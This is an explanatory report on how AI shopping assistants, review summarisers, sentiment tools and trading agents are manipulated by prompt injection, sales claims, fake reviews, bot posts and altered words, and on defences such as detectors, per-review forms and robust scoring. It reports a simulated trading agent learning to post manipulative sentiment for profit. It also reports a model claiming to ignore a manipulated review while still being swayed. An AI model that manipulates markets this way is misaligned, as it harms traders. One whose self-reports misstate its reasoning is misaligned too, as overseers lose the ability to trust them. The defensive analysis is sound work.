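Language models also respond to ordinary sales talk. In Paeng's experiment, the persuasive version of the document contained an emotional story, hints that the product was the latest thing and an unsupported claim that it ranked first, but no instruction. This version raised the target product's appearance rate with Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 26% to 70%, although the increase with Opus could be due to chance.

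Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured the effect of a single sentence in money. They showed models two products matched on price, rating and specifications, added a sales claim to one of them, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. If S(g) is the share of trials in which the model chooses the product with the claim when it costs g per cent more,

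price equivalent = the smallest g for which S(g) ≤ ½

Comparing products only at equal prices hides large differences in how much a claim affects the model's choice. At equal prices, GPT-4o almost always chose a product with a strong bestseller claim over one without it, but it also almost always chose a product with an added neutral sentence. It still chose the product with the bestseller claim when that product cost about 13% more, but it stopped favouring the one with the neutral sentence at a price about 2% higher.

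With GPT-4o, the strongest bestseller claim offset a price increase of 21.4%. The model would be as likely to recommend a kettle with the claim at about $36.40 as an identical kettle without it at $30. With Claude Sonnet, the same claim offset an 8% increase. A recommendation by experts offset a 19.8% increase with GPT-4o and 1.6% with Claude Sonnet. A warning that few were left in stock offset very little with any of the models that seriously considered both options.

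The audit covered seven models and 113,472 trials, but only 12 pairs of products, all headphones or coffee machines. Its figures also partly measure how sensitive a model is to price. Amazon's Nova Micro kept choosing some products at more than twice the price, mainly because it hardly responded to price. A bestseller claim can be true and useful, so a model isn't necessarily wrong to give it some weight. But a seller can make such a claim for free, and the models had no way to check it.

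Generic praise in reviews can have a similar effect. Hou, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *ANTIDOTE*, collected 131,459 reviews of 2,085 products from the Chinese shopping platforms JD and Taobao. Only about 20% of the review text they sampled described or judged a concrete feature. They took the product that a language model had ranked last in each category and added a sentence of generic praise to some of its reviews. The more reviews they altered, the higher the model ranked the product, although the praise added no new information about it.

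False claims about specific features also raised a product's ranking. When Hou and colleagues added them to 20% of the last-ranked product's reviews, GPT-5.5 moved it up 13 places, in categories that averaged about 52 products. When they added them to every review, it rose 40 places.

A real seller can't edit customers' reviews and would have to add new ones. For fakes to make up 20% of the kettle's reviews, its seller would have to add 100 to the existing 400, which would cost about $1,700 on Amazon. That is far more fakes than the 27 needed to raise the displayed rating by half a star. A new product with 20 genuine reviews would need only five fakes to reach 20%.

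Persuasive fake reviews have an advantage over prompt injections because they contain no instruction for a filter to find. They also sway shoppers, so a seller who wants to influence AI recommendations may have little reason to try anything more elaborate.

### Defences and their costs

Warning the model is the simplest defence, but it is unreliable. Paeng tried several warnings after injecting the earbud document. Telling the models to watch for injections raised the target's appearances from 8% to 20% with Opus and left Sonnet at about the same level. A list of objective criteria, such as battery life and price, worked better, with 36% for Opus and 22% for Sonnet, but neither model returned to its original rate.

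Asking the model to explain itself didn't help either. When Paeng required a verdict on every document, Opus detected the injection in every trial. In 96% of trials it also wrote that it would judge the products on their merits, yet it still put the target in the top two only 4% of the time. A company therefore can't rely on a model's claim to have ignored a manipulated review.

Removing suspicious text before the model receives it avoids this problem if a detector can find that text. Yin and colleagues tested three ready-made detectors. The best, Meta's Prompt Guard, was good at catching the fixed instruction but missed almost all the text written by a language model, which was the most effective kind. After the researchers trained it on examples of the seven attacks, it detected nearly all of them. It might do worse against an attack that wasn't among its examples.

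When one description in ten contained an attack, about 29% of the descriptions the trained detector flagged were harmless. Real injections are probably much rarer. If one of the kettle's 400 reviews contained an injection, the detector would wrongly flag about 11 honest ones, based on the false positive rate implied by the researchers' test with equal numbers of attacked and harmless descriptions. Leaving 11 honest reviews out of a summary does little harm, so a detector that makes too many mistakes to be used for deleting reviews could still be good enough for choosing which ones to summarise.

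Microsoft blocks known attack patterns in its own assistants, separates the user's instructions from outside content, and lets users inspect and delete what the assistant remembers. These measures make attacks harder, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that no filter or extra training can guarantee safety while one model both reads untrusted text and decides what to do. They recommend limiting what any piece of untrusted text can affect.

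Researchers have compared three designs for summarising product reviews with a language model. One gives the model all the reviews at once, which is convenient but highly vulnerable to manipulation. Another asks the model to cite a review for each benefit or downside, so a shopper can check what the summary includes by doing some reading. The citations don't show what the summary leaves out, so a seller could still hide a kettle's leaking lid.

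The safest of the three designs gives the model one kettle review at a time. The model fills in a fixed form, recording for instance whether the reviewer criticises the lid, and an ordinary program then adds up the 400 forms. An instruction injected into a review can falsify only that review's form, so it can do no more harm than an ordinary fake review. If it turned one complaint about the lid into praise, the total would fall from 40 complaints to 39.

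This protection depends on keeping free text out of the forms. If a second model wrote the final summary from the first model's sentences, an instruction could pass from the first to the second. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) describes a shopping assistant that goes further and reduces each review to two whole numbers, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for its relevance. The kettle review would score low for support and high for relevance, so the assistant could rank the kettle lower but couldn't tell the shopper that the lid leaks.

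A form with more questions preserves more detail, but somebody has to choose the questions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that a language model could propose them, for example based on the type of product. A form that asks about price and build will still miss an unexpected fault, such as a handle that gets too hot, which is often what a manufacturer most needs to hear about.

Processing each review separately also takes more computing. With 200 words of instructions per request, the model would process 80,000 words of instructions alone for 400 reviews. A shop could reduce the amount of computing by processing each review once, when it arrives, and storing the result.

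Hou and colleagues designed a defence against repeated praise. A language model extracts each claim about a concrete feature, discards generic praise and merges claims that mean the same thing, so that repeating a claim adds nothing. In a test using GPT-5.5, with false claims in every review, the last-ranked product rose 14 places with the defence, compared with 40 without it. The defence increased the text processed for each recommendation from about 87,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to about 150,000, and the time from 20 seconds to 23.

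The greater drawback is that merging also discards how many customers agree, so a single invented complaint would count as much as forty honest ones about the kettle's lid. The defence doesn't check whether any claim is true, which explains why false claims in only 20% of the reviews still moved the product up 10 places.

Counting every review separately keeps the 40 complaints, but if the kettle's seller buys 27 five-star reviews, it counts those too. So even if a company has stopped every prompt injection, it still has to find out which reviews are genuine to know how common a fault is.

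## Can fake accounts distort what companies and traders learn from social media?

Fake accounts can distort the sentiment measured on social media, and the distortion is harder to check than in product reviews. A shopping site can look up whether a reviewer bought a kettle, but anyone can post on X (formerly Twitter) that its lid leaks. Posts also have no star rating to compare with the classifier's label, and one account can repeat the same complaint 20 times in an afternoon. A company facing a wave of angry posts wants to know within hours whether it has a crisis, so it has little time to investigate the accounts.

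Fake accounts can make a view look common by repeating it, or they can report an event that never happened. Suppose the kettle's maker normally sees two complaints a week about the lid and suddenly counts 300 posts in a day. If 12 automated accounts posted 240 of them and 60 customers wrote the other 60, most of the posts are fake, but the maker should still inspect the lid. An invented report that a kettle exploded and killed someone can do damage with a single post if people believe it.

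### The Cracker Barrel logo

On 19 August 2025 Cracker Barrel, an American chain of country-style restaurants, introduced a plainer logo. The year before, its chief executive, Julie Felss Masino, had announced a plan to modernise the chain because she thought it was losing relevance. Within hours of the logo's introduction, X filled with mockery, complaints that the logo was "woke" and calls for a boycott.

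Cracker Barrel restored the old logo about a week later, and its shares rose 8% the next day (Durbin, 2025, *Cracker Barrel’s inconvenient fact*). The company also deleted diversity pages from its website. In September it dropped its plan to remodel its restaurants (Fortune, 2025), having remodelled only four of the 660.

The best-known estimate of how much of the outrage at Cracker Barrel was automated comes from PeakMetrics, a company that sells social media monitoring. It flagged 44.5% of a sample of 52,000 posts from the first 24 hours as likely automated. Gizmodo's *Cracker Barrel Outrage Was Almost Certainly Driven by Bots, Researchers Say* reports that only about 1,000 of those posts called for a boycott, and that PeakMetrics flagged 49% of them. X users and bots posted about two million times on the subject between 19 August and 5 September, and the flagged share was 24%, so the claim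 that bots wrote nearly half the posts is at best true of the first day.

PeakMetrics mentions two signs of automation in its summary. The wording was identical in 70% of the boycott posts, and some accounts posted the same message 10 to 20 times. At that rate, 25 to 49 accounts could have produced all of the roughly 490 flagged boycott posts. But people also copy slogans. If 70% of the posts shared their wording and PeakMetrics flagged only 49%, it must have treated at least 21% as human despite the copied text. PeakMetrics doesn't explain in the summary how it decides that a post is automated or how often it is wrong.

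The error rates matter a lot. If a bot detector catches a share c of automated posts and wrongly flags a share f of human ones,

true share automated = (share flagged − f) / (c − f)

PeakMetrics' two figures could then mean quite different things, depending on error rates that are invented here for illustration:

| Automated posts caught | Human posts wrongly flagged | True share, first day | True share, whole period |
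|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 88% | 42% |
| 90% | 10% | 43% | 18% |
| 90% | 20% | 35% | 6% |

Bots probably played a larger part at the start of the dispute, because the error rates would have to change a great deal during it to explain the fall from 44.5% to 24%. The exact shares are much less reliable.

A second monitoring company, Cyabra, found that 21% of the profiles in the conversation were fake. This can't be compared directly with PeakMetrics' finding, because a fifth of the profiles could write far more or far less than a fifth of the posts. Cyabra also points out that Cracker Barrel's shares fell about 10.5% within a few days, while the fake accounts were active. Investors could equally have been reacting to criticism from real people. Both companies have a commercial interest in making fake accounts look like a serious problem.

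### Does it matter if the anger was real?

PeakMetrics' findings give companies a good reason not to ignore this kind of outrage, although Gizmodo suggests they might now do so because bots aren't customers. PeakMetrics concluded that "bots did not originate the dissatisfaction." Accounts run by people posted the early complaints, and bots then repeated them, which doesn't make the complaints false. Discarding every flagged post would still leave about 29,000 posts from the first day's sample and 1.5 million from the whole period.

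However, the real people who post about a company aren't necessarily its customers. PeakMetrics describes the accounts that started the campaign as ideological activists with a history of such disputes. According to the headline of Durbin's article, the people who loved the old logo had stopped going to the restaurants. If so, many of the complaints were sincere but came from people whose boycott would cost the company little.

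We can't tell for certain from sales figures how many actual diners objected. The number of customers was already down 1% in early August, before the new logo appeared. In September, the company told investors it expected lower sales and fewer customers over the coming year (Durbin, 2025, *Cracker Barrel sees lower sales, weaker customer traffic ahead in coming year*). The dispute may have driven diners away, but the forecast could also partly reflect the decline that the new logo was meant to stop.

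Cracker Barrel restored its old logo before PeakMetrics could have finished its count, which runs to 5 September. Nobody knows whether the figures would have changed the decision, and it isn't obvious that they should have. A handful of genuine complaints about a leaking kettle is enough to act on, because the maker can test the lid. A logo has no such fault to test, so the decision should depend on how many customers dislike the new one and whether they care enough to eat elsewhere. A count of posts is a poor measure of both, even with the bots removed.

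The dispute also had consequences that a sentiment score would not capture. Masino is leaving the company, and it will pay for her security indefinitely after she leaves (Dunham, 2026, *Cracker Barrel CEO gets indefinite security after logo backlash*).

### The false Associated Press tweet

In 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), one of the world's largest news agencies. At 1:07:50 pm New York time on 23 April, they used it to post a false report that there had been two explosions at the White House and that Barack Obama was injured. The US Department of Justice later charged members of the Syrian Electronic Army, a group that supported the Syrian government.

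The false report briefly wiped about $140 billion off the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, according to Carrier Management (2013). Baldauf and Mollner (2016) found in *Fast Traders Make a Quick Buck* that a Toronto fund tracking the index fell nearly 1% in just over two minutes. At 1:10:02 an AP journalist tweeted that the account had been hacked, and a White House correspondent said much the same four seconds later. Prices recovered about as quickly as they had fallen.

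Monitoring firms could do little in the time available. One of them, Dataminr, warned its clients at 1:11, after the recovery had begun. The text contained clues to the hoax, such as "Barack Obama", which the AP would normally have written as "President Obama" or "Obama". But the account was a trusted source, so the checks that usually catch a hoax from a newly created account didn't help.

People still disagree about who sold first. Rogow (2013), in *Hoax Shows Growth in Algorithmic Trading*, blamed a program that searched trusted news sources for combinations of words such as "explosion" and "White House", possibly run by a small firm. Two weeks after the crash, regulators had not identified the firm. Eric Hunsader of the market research company Nanex thought that people made the first trades and that programs started selling once prices were falling. He told Gandel (2013), in *Tweet Retreat*,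 that high-frequency trading firms, whose programs normally react within milliseconds, took 15 seconds to respond.

The evidence is better for what automated traders did next. A market depends on traders who leave standing offers to buy and sell. When bad news arrives, an offer to buy at the old price is too high, and a fast program can cancel it before anyone accepts. With fewer offers left, each sale pushes the price down further. A trader quoted by ITIF (2013) said the computers had mostly cancelled orders rather than started trades. Automatic stop-loss orders, which sell a share once it falls to a set price, added to the selling.

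Baldauf and Mollner's data from the Toronto Stock Exchange fit this account. Brokers with faster clients had relatively few standing offers accepted in the first moments after the tweet, when those trades tended to lose money, and relatively more later, when such trades were profitable again. Slower traders were left with the losses. The data group traders by broker, so they don't show which programs reacted to the tweet itself.

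Some automated traders avoided the crash. Rogow reports that their programs looked for confirmation, such as from other verified sources, and stopped trading when they found none.

A false report can move share prices even when no account has been hijacked. On 7 April 2025 an X account with about 1,100 followers posted that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause on most tariffs. Dozens of accounts with paid verification badges repeated the claim, followed by one with more than 850,000 followers, and then CNBC and Reuters reported it. Michigan Public's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs led to multitrillion-dollar market* (2025) puts the swing in share values at $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18 am. The post appeared around 10:11, so it can't have caused all of it. The post seems to have been a garbled version of a television interview, and there is no evidence that its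 author meant to deceive anyone.

The people behind a false report about the company Farmland Partners had a clear motive. Before publishing it, they had bet that the company's share price would fall, according to CU Boulder (2025).

### Can one altered word mislead a stock prediction?

A less conspicuous attack would target the programs that analyse the news rather than the news itself. *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tested this on three neural networks that used tweets and past prices to predict whether a share would rise or fall the next day. The data covered 88 stocks from 2014 to 2016.

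An attacker can't edit other people's tweets, so the researchers copied a real tweet about a stock, replaced one word with a supposed synonym and added the copy to the day's tweets as if someone had quoted the original. In one example, details to be "filled in" became details to be "exercised in". The extra tweet reversed 12% to 20% of the predictions that had been correct, depending on the network and the method. Changing a word at random reversed 5% to 12%.

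Xie and colleagues then simulated an investor with $10,000 who bought whatever one of the networks expected to rise and sold it a day later. After about two years, the attack left the investor $3,200 worse off.

That loss is a poor guide to what would happen in a real market, because the researchers attacked only correct predictions, and an attacker can't know in advance which ones those will be. Good models then were right about 60% of the time. In the simulation, the attack reversed 16.8% of the network's correct predictions. That rate would cut 60% accuracy to 50%, no better than a coin toss. But an attacker who targeted every prediction would also turn some wrong ones into right ones. If the rate were the same for both, accuracy would fall only to about 57%.

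The attacker also needed full access to the network to find the right word. The investor's losses wouldn't automatically go to the attacker, who would have to know how the investor was going to trade and bet accordingly, or mislead enough investors to move the price. The simulation used historical prices, so it couldn't test whether the attack would move them.

Later work reports larger effects on some models. In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) altered headlines with lookalike letters and with hidden text that programs still process. Altering headlines on a single day lowered a simulated trading system's annual return by an average of 3.67 percentage points and a maximum of 17.70, according to the survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026). FinBERT, a version of BERT for financial text, misread 67% or 99% of the headlines, depending on the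 kind of change.

Feeding manipulated text to a real fund's program is harder than feeding it to one in a laboratory. The investment newsletter klementoninvesting argues that funds typically use real Twitter data or official news feeds, so an attacker would have to break into the feed. This objection is fair for altered headlines from established news agencies but weaker for social media, where anyone can add a post. The AP hackers avoided the obstacle by taking over a source that traders already trusted.

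### Trading agents that believe false news

Language models now make some trading decisions. Robinhood, an American broker, lets customers connect AI agents that trade for them. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) tested how such an agent reacts to fabricated news about 15 American stocks. Prompt injection changed its decision 14% of the time, while invented information about the company or the market changed it 62%.

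The difference makes sense because an agent that trades on news has reason to ignore a stranger's instructions but should respond to a report that a company's chief executive has been arrested. The agent understood the false reports correctly but couldn't check them, so it relied on superficial signs of credibility. Removing those signs from one false report, without changing its claim, cut its success rate from 100% to zero.

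Better models were still vulnerable. GPT-4o completely resisted some kinds of manipulation, but invented facts still changed its decision 93% of the time, and GPT-5 did no better. Arranging several agents in a hierarchy reduced the manipulation's success rate to 9%, but having them debate as equals didn't help, with a success rate of 74%.

These figures probably overstate the danger to an investor with a more careful system. The main agent was a short program built on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, and it traded no real money. Wang and Saxena also counted any change in the decision as a success, even if the attacker wouldn't have profited. In a different test, on Bitcoin data, a program called AutoRedTrader generated fake financial news and refined it based on the agent's reactions. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* reports that 69% of the fakes reached the agent's decision but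 only 26.7% changed the trade.

An automated trading agent might also produce the misleading posts. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025) describes an agent that could use a language model to post on a feed followed by other traders in a simulated market. Through trial and error, the agent learned to raise its profits by manipulating the sentiment of its posts. A firm that rewarded a real agent only for profit might get the same behaviour without asking for it.

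## How can a business keep manipulated reviews from misleading its decisions?

No detector catches every fake review, so some will reach a business's figures. The business can limit the damage by choosing carefully how it turns reviews into a score, and by checking the score against other evidence before doing anything expensive.

Suppose a rival posts 40 fake one-star reviews of the kettle, which has 400 genuine reviews. The sentiment classifier correctly labels all 40 as negative. The mean rating falls from 4.2 to 3.91, and the negative share rises from 10% to 18.2%. The median, the middle rating when the reviews are sorted from lowest to highest, stays at five stars because 240 of the 440 reviews are five-star.

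But the median would also have stayed at five if 40 real customers had reported a leaking lid. It wouldn't fall until the kettle had 80 more one-star reviews, and by then a quarter of all its reviews would be negative. Unless a business has some other way to tell fake complaints from real ones, making its score harder to manipulate also makes it slower to show a fault.

### How far one review can move a score

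If a product has n reviews with a mean of m, and someone adds reviews that all have v stars, the number needed to bring the mean to a target t is

extra reviews needed = n × (t − m) / (v − t)

By this calculation, the kettle would need 27 five-star reviews to raise its mean to 4.25, or three if it had only 40 reviews. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) made a similar calculation for AI agents that carry public ratings on blockchains. The typical agent needed one more top rating to reach a score of 90, and between 68% and 88% of agents needed five or fewer. An attacker would need about half of all the ratings to control a median completely.

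A median also removes a reason to exaggerate. A customer who thinks the kettle deserves three stars can lower the mean further by giving it one, but if the median is five, a one-star rating affects it no more than a three-star rating would. *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review* (2018) proves that under a median no reviewer can bring the score closer to their own opinion by misreporting it. The proof assumes one rating per person, so the guarantee doesn't apply to a rival with 40 accounts.

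Some scores fall between the mean and the median. *Robust Sparse Voting* (2022) measures each rating r from a neutral point, such as three stars, and takes as the score the value of z that minimises

z² / (2L) + Σ |z − r|

The second term alone would give the median. The first pulls the score towards neutral until there are enough ratings to outweigh it, and prevents any added rating from moving the score by more than L. Suppose the kettle had only ten reviews, in the same proportions as now. One fake one-star review would cut the mean from 4.2 to 3.91, as much as 40 fakes do with 400 reviews. With L set to 0.1, the formula's score would fall only from 3.6 to 3.5. The drawback is that a good new kettle starts at 3.6 instead of 4.2.

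According to *Solidago* (2022), the rating platform Tournesol uses that value of L but replaces the median with the 20th percentile. This favours things that nearly everyone likes over things that half the raters love and half hate. It also gives a small group more power. An attacker would need 321 one-star reviews to pull the kettle's median down to one star, but only 51 to do the same to its 20th percentile.

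Resistance to manipulation is therefore a poor goal on its own. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) measures it as the squared difference between the score with the attack and the score without it. For the kettle, this is about 0.085 with the mean and zero with the median. A site that gave every product five stars would also get zero, so the paper separately requires estimates to settle quickly as ratings accumulate.

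### Counting only verified purchases

A business can also ignore reviews without a verified purchase mark. If all 400 genuine reviews have the mark and only four of the 40 fakes do, the mean score of the remaining reviews is 4.17, and 10.9% of them are negative. Unlike the median, this mean would still fall if 40 real buyers complained.

There is some evidence that a verified-purchase mark improves reviews even when it is optional. Kokkodis, Lappas and Kane (2022), in *Optional purchase verification in e‐commerce platforms*, studied 336,043 book reviews from before and after the introduction of such a mark. Fake reviews became less common afterwards. Most of them had been positive, so ratings fell and became more representative. Reviews also became longer and more helpful.

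The mark works less well when many genuine reviewers don't have it. Suppose that only 200 of the kettle's 400 reviewers bought it from the site. The others bought it elsewhere, from a shop that happened to receive most of a leaky batch, and they wrote 30 of the 40 complaints. The negative share then depends heavily on which reviews the business counts:

| Reviews counted | Before the attack | After 40 fakes, four of them verified |
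|---|---|---|
| All, equally | 10% | 18.2% |
| Verified only | 5% | 6.9% |
| Unverified at half weight | 8.3% | 14.6% |

Counting only verified reviews almost stops the attack, but it hides half the problem with the lid even when there is no attack. Giving unverified reviews half weight reduces both errors but removes neither.

In September 2016, Steam stopped counting reviews towards a game's score if the reviewer had activated the game with a code, called a key, but left those reviews on the page. Developers had been giving away keys in exchange for positive reviews. Valve (2016) found at least 160 games with much better reviews from key users than from people who had bought the game on Steam. After the change, about 14% of games moved to a different score category, mostly because they had been close to a cut-off, and about 200 lost their score.

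The change exposed some doubtful scores but also created others. PC Invasion's *Steam user review score changes analysed showing massive changes* lists the biggest movements among 428 games. Lands of Devastation fell from 86 to 16 as its count went from 166 reviews to 12, as one would expect if its developer had bought praise. TheOrbChambers rose from 74 to 100, but its new score counted only three of its 123 reviews. A developer writing for Game Developer reported that people who bought the developer's games on Steam liked them, while people who got keys in bundles had mixed opinions, so the new score left out much of the criticism. Valve acknowledged that some key users were Kickstarter backers, who had paid for the game before it existed.

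A missing purchase record doesn't prove that a competitor wrote the review. *Reviews Without a Purchase* (Anderson and Simester, 2014) found that about 5% of the reviews on a large retailer's website were by customers with no record of buying the product. These reviews were significantly more negative than the others, but they came from more than 12,000 of the firm's best customers, who averaged over 150 purchases each. The reviews included less about how the items fitted or felt and contained more signs of deception, so a business may still be right to ignore them. The low ratings also reduced demand for at least 12 months, according to Cision's *Deception in online reviews*.

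Anyone who buys a product can get the "verified purchase" mark, and paid reviewers whom Amazon sellers refund already do. *Anduin* (2026) describes the same weakness in marketplaces for AI agents. If a marketplace ranks services by the number of paying customers, owners can pay their own services from many accounts at almost no cost.

A rival gets no such refund from the seller, so 40 verified complaints would cost it about $1,280 at $30 a kettle plus sales tax. This makes the verified mark better evidence for a complaint than for praise. The rival could return the kettles to get its money back, but the maker could then inspect them and find that the lids don't leak.

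### Weighting reviewers by their history

Instead of ignoring a reviewer, a platform can give the reviewer less weight. Dai, Jin and colleagues (2012), in *Aggregation of Consumer Ratings*, treated each Yelp rating as a restaurant's true quality plus an error. If a reviewer's errors have variance σ², the reviewer's precision is 1/σ², and precise reviewers should count for more. Leaving out their other adjustments,

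weighted average = Σ (rating × precision) / Σ precision

The researchers fitted their model to every rating of 4,101 Seattle restaurants. Reviewers with Yelp's "elite" badge were more precise than the rest. The full model also corrects for harsh and generous reviewers and gives recent ratings more weight, because a restaurant that has risen from two stars to four is a better choice than one that has fallen from four to two. By the end of the data, between 19% and 41% of restaurants had a simple average more than 0.15 stars away from the adjusted one, depending on how they interpreted a general decline in ratings.

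If each of the kettle's 40 fake reviewers counted for a quarter as much as a genuine one, the negative share would rise only to 12.2%. In practice, many genuine reviewers are newcomers, so their reviews would count for less too. Giving recent reviews extra weight would help the attacker, whose fakes are the newest. Dai and colleagues designed their method to stay accurate as restaurants change, but a score that responds quickly to a new chef will also respond quickly to fake reviews from a broker.

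Other systems lower a reviewer's reputation as their ratings move away from other people's, an approach described in *A Robust Reputation-based Group Ranking System and its Resistance to Bribery* (2020). The first customers to report a faulty batch would look unreliable under such a rule. The paper's own version allows for ratings that cluster around several values, which should protect some honest reviewers in the minority, and it was much more robust to bribery.

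All such systems need enough honest raters to compare people with. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) simulated AI agents rating one another and found that pooled scores stayed reliable only while most raters were honest, then failed suddenly. A system can also fail when far fewer than half of its raters are bad. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) simulated 10,750 volunteers rating the notes that add context to posts on X. The system's filter stopped removing bad raters once they made up about 12% of the total, because they had begun to shift the consensus it compared them with.

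An attacker needs only 12% of one product's reviews, not 12% of the whole site's. *Hijacking online reviews* (2026) modeled a site that shows popular items to more people and found that a few well-chosen attacks did more damage than many scattered ones, because the site then amplified them.

*Rating through Voting* (2012) reports a more encouraging result. It tested its rating system by adding top ratings to unpopular films and bottom ratings to popular ones, until there were two fake ratings for every genuine one. The system's rankings still held up well, presumably because it relies on how the same people rated other films. A program that had only one film's ratings would have no basis for favoring the smaller group.

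### A rating system that limits fake accounts

*Iolaus* (Molavi Kakhki, Kliman-Silver and Mislove, 2013) describes a system for weighting reviewers on sites like Yelp, where users can add each other as friends. The system treats each friendship as a pipe of equal capacity, and a reviewer's weight is the amount that can flow from them to the person looking at the rating. If a broker creates 1,000 accounts that are all friends with one another but have only three friendships with real users, their combined weight is at most three.

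Bought reviews need a different defence because their writers have real friends. The system therefore replaces each star rating with its rank among all the reviewer's ratings, so five stars from someone who gives everything five stars counts as an average rating.

The researchers tested this on about 1.9 million Yelp ratings of businesses in Boston and San Francisco. They took 111 businesses with ten ratings each, simulated attacks on behalf of some of the lowest-ranked ones, and measured how many places those businesses rose. With up to 200 bought ratings or fake links to real users, the businesses rose much less than they did under SumUp, an earlier system. Bought ratings still did more damage than fake accounts.

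The extra protection made the ratings slightly less useful. In *User Participation and Honesty in Online Rating Systems*, Davoust and Esfandiari (2016) estimated how often each system put two businesses in the same order as the user had, based on 500 active users. The figure was 0.702 in Boston, compared with 0.724 for Yelp's own filtered average, and 0.703 in San Francisco, compared with 0.712. They consider this a real defect, since people use ratings to predict whether they will like a place.

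One proposed method counts only reviewers connected by a chain of agreement. On Boston data, it predicted users' ratings better than Yelp's filter did. But only 25,936 of about 80,000 users had rated at least two businesses in common with another user, so the method can't help most people who rarely write reviews.

### What a firm can do from outside the platform

Only the platform can change how its score works or look up who bought what. A firm that copies public reviews has their stars, dates and text, and sometimes a verified purchase mark. It can calculate its own median and, if it has the mark, a verified-only share, then compare these with the ordinary figures. If the figures for a product suddenly diverge, the firm should find out why.

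The firm can also set an alert for sudden changes, but the alert should account for the number of reviews. If the kettle gets 20 reviews a week and two are normally negative, chance will produce four or more negative reviews in 13% of weeks, or about seven times a year. With 100 reviews a week and ten normally negative, the number of negative reviews will at least double by chance only about once in 500 weeks.

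An alert can show that reviews have changed without showing why. Valve's tool for detecting unusual review activity notifies staff, who investigate the cause, as the company explained in Shacknews' *Valve to remove off-topic review bombs from Steam scores*. If they decide that the reviews are about something unrelated to the game, Valve leaves that whole period out of the score, including any honest reviews, according to PC Gamer's *Valve takes steps against Steam review bombs*. Steamworks' *User Reviews* advises developers to first find out where the reviews came from, in case the developers have introduced a bug.

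Staff can read a sample of reviews by hand to check whether the classifier has misclassified any and whether the complaints describe the same fault. They can't reliably pick out the fakes, though, and are especially likely to believe a false complaint. Some reviews also give a reader almost nothing to judge. In Meng and colleagues' sample of 1,000 Amazon reviews, one in ten had fewer than four words. Staff should choose the sample at random rather than read the reviews at the top of the page, because Valve found that small groups of users could consistently push particular reviews up by marking them as helpful.

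Waiting also helps, because a firm that keeps dated copies of reviews can recalculate last month's figures after the platform has deleted more fakes, and can see what later customers write. *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*, by He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, found that the average new rating fell from 4.4 to 4.1 stars in the eight weeks after sellers stopped recruiting reviewers. A business that wants to copy a rival's popular lid could wait that long before paying for the tooling.

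A business can best check reviews against information that a fake reviewer can't easily change. A manufacturer can use its own records of returns, warranty claims and support calls, which an investor or a competitor usually doesn't have. Venable's *Advertising Law Tool Kit* (2026), a law firm's guide, advises companies to monitor online reviews alongside warranty claims, direct complaints and reports from retailers. Reviews on a second site are a weaker check, because the brokers that Singapore's regulator investigated sold reviews on several platforms.

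Automatic actions, such as delisting a supplier or stopping shipments, could wait until a second source shows the same problem. If an alert based on 20 reviews a week goes off by chance in 13% of weeks, and warranty claims independently rise by chance in 5%, both will happen in the same week about once every three years. But if a real fault has an 80% chance of triggering the review alert in its first week and a 60% chance of triggering the warranty alert, both will go off that week only 48% of the time. Waiting for both therefore suits actions that are costly to reverse, while a single alert should be enough for someone to inspect the kettle.

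### A recall inquiry or a fraud report?

Suppose the maker collects 100 reviews a week from all the shops that sell its kettle, and 10 are normally negative. This week 20 are negative, and most of the extra ones say the lid leaks boiling water. The maker has to decide whether to start a recall inquiry or report the reviews as fraud.

Chance is an unlikely explanation. The maker might start by treating a real fault and an attack as equally likely, then look at warranty claims about the lid. Using the figures above, it expects claims to rise in the same week 60% of the time if the fault is real and 5% if it isn't.

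If claims have risen, the odds of a fault are therefore 12 to 1, a probability of 92%. If they haven't, the odds are 40 to 95, which is still a probability of 30%. Customers can post a complaint the same evening but may take weeks to send a kettle back, so the lack of a rise in claims is only moderate evidence of fraud.

The cost of each mistake matters as much as the probability. The maker should inspect the kettles if

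probability of a fault × cost of missing it > cost of the inspection

If an inspection costs $2,000 and missing a fault costs $200,000, the inspection is worthwhile whenever the probability of a fault exceeds 1%. At 30%, the maker should inspect, even though it thinks an attack is more likely. It can report the suspicious reviews to the platforms the same day, since this takes little effort and doesn't interfere with the inspection. It shouldn't remove the reviews from its own figures yet.

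Waiting can be dangerous as well as expensive. Public Interest Network (2024) describes a juicer that drew 261 complaints, 47 of them involving injuries. One woman said hers had exploded and cut her stomach. The company took two years to recall 469,000 juicers in the United States.

American law also limits how long the maker can deliberate. The CPSC, the US regulator of consumer product safety, requires companies to report immediately any defect that could create a substantial risk of injury, even if nobody has been hurt. Boiling water escaping from a lid might well create such a risk. After ten working days, the CPSC normally presumes that a company knows whatever a diligent investigation would have found. Filing a report doesn't commit the company to a recall.

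The maker could therefore pull 60 kettles from the latest batch and boil them that afternoon. If several leak, it should stop shipments and report the defect, even if a rival wrote some of the reviews. If none leaks, a fault that affects one kettle in 20 is unlikely, because a test of 60 would miss it only about 5% of the time. That result would make the maker's fraud report much stronger, though it should also check older batches and watch returns for another few weeks.

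## What does the law forbid, and how is it enforced?

In the United States, the UK and the EU, a business that writes or buys fake reviews breaks the law, and one that hides genuine criticism often does too. These laws are aimed at businesses, so they don't cover an ordinary customer who exaggerates out of spite. They differ most over platforms and over companies whose software writes reviews:

| | United States | UK | EU |
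|---|---|---|---|
| Writer | Liable if a business, or someone who sells reviews | Liable if a business | Liable if a business |
| Buyer | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| Broker | Liable for selling fakes | Liable for offering the service | Liable if it submits fakes to promote a product |
| Platform | Not liable just for hosting fakes, but liable for misrepresenting reviews | Must take reasonable steps to keep fakes out | Must say whether and how it checks reviews |
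| Toolmaker | Possibly, if it has reason to know of fraud | Possibly, if the tool counts as helping businesses post fakes | No specific rule |

### The American rule

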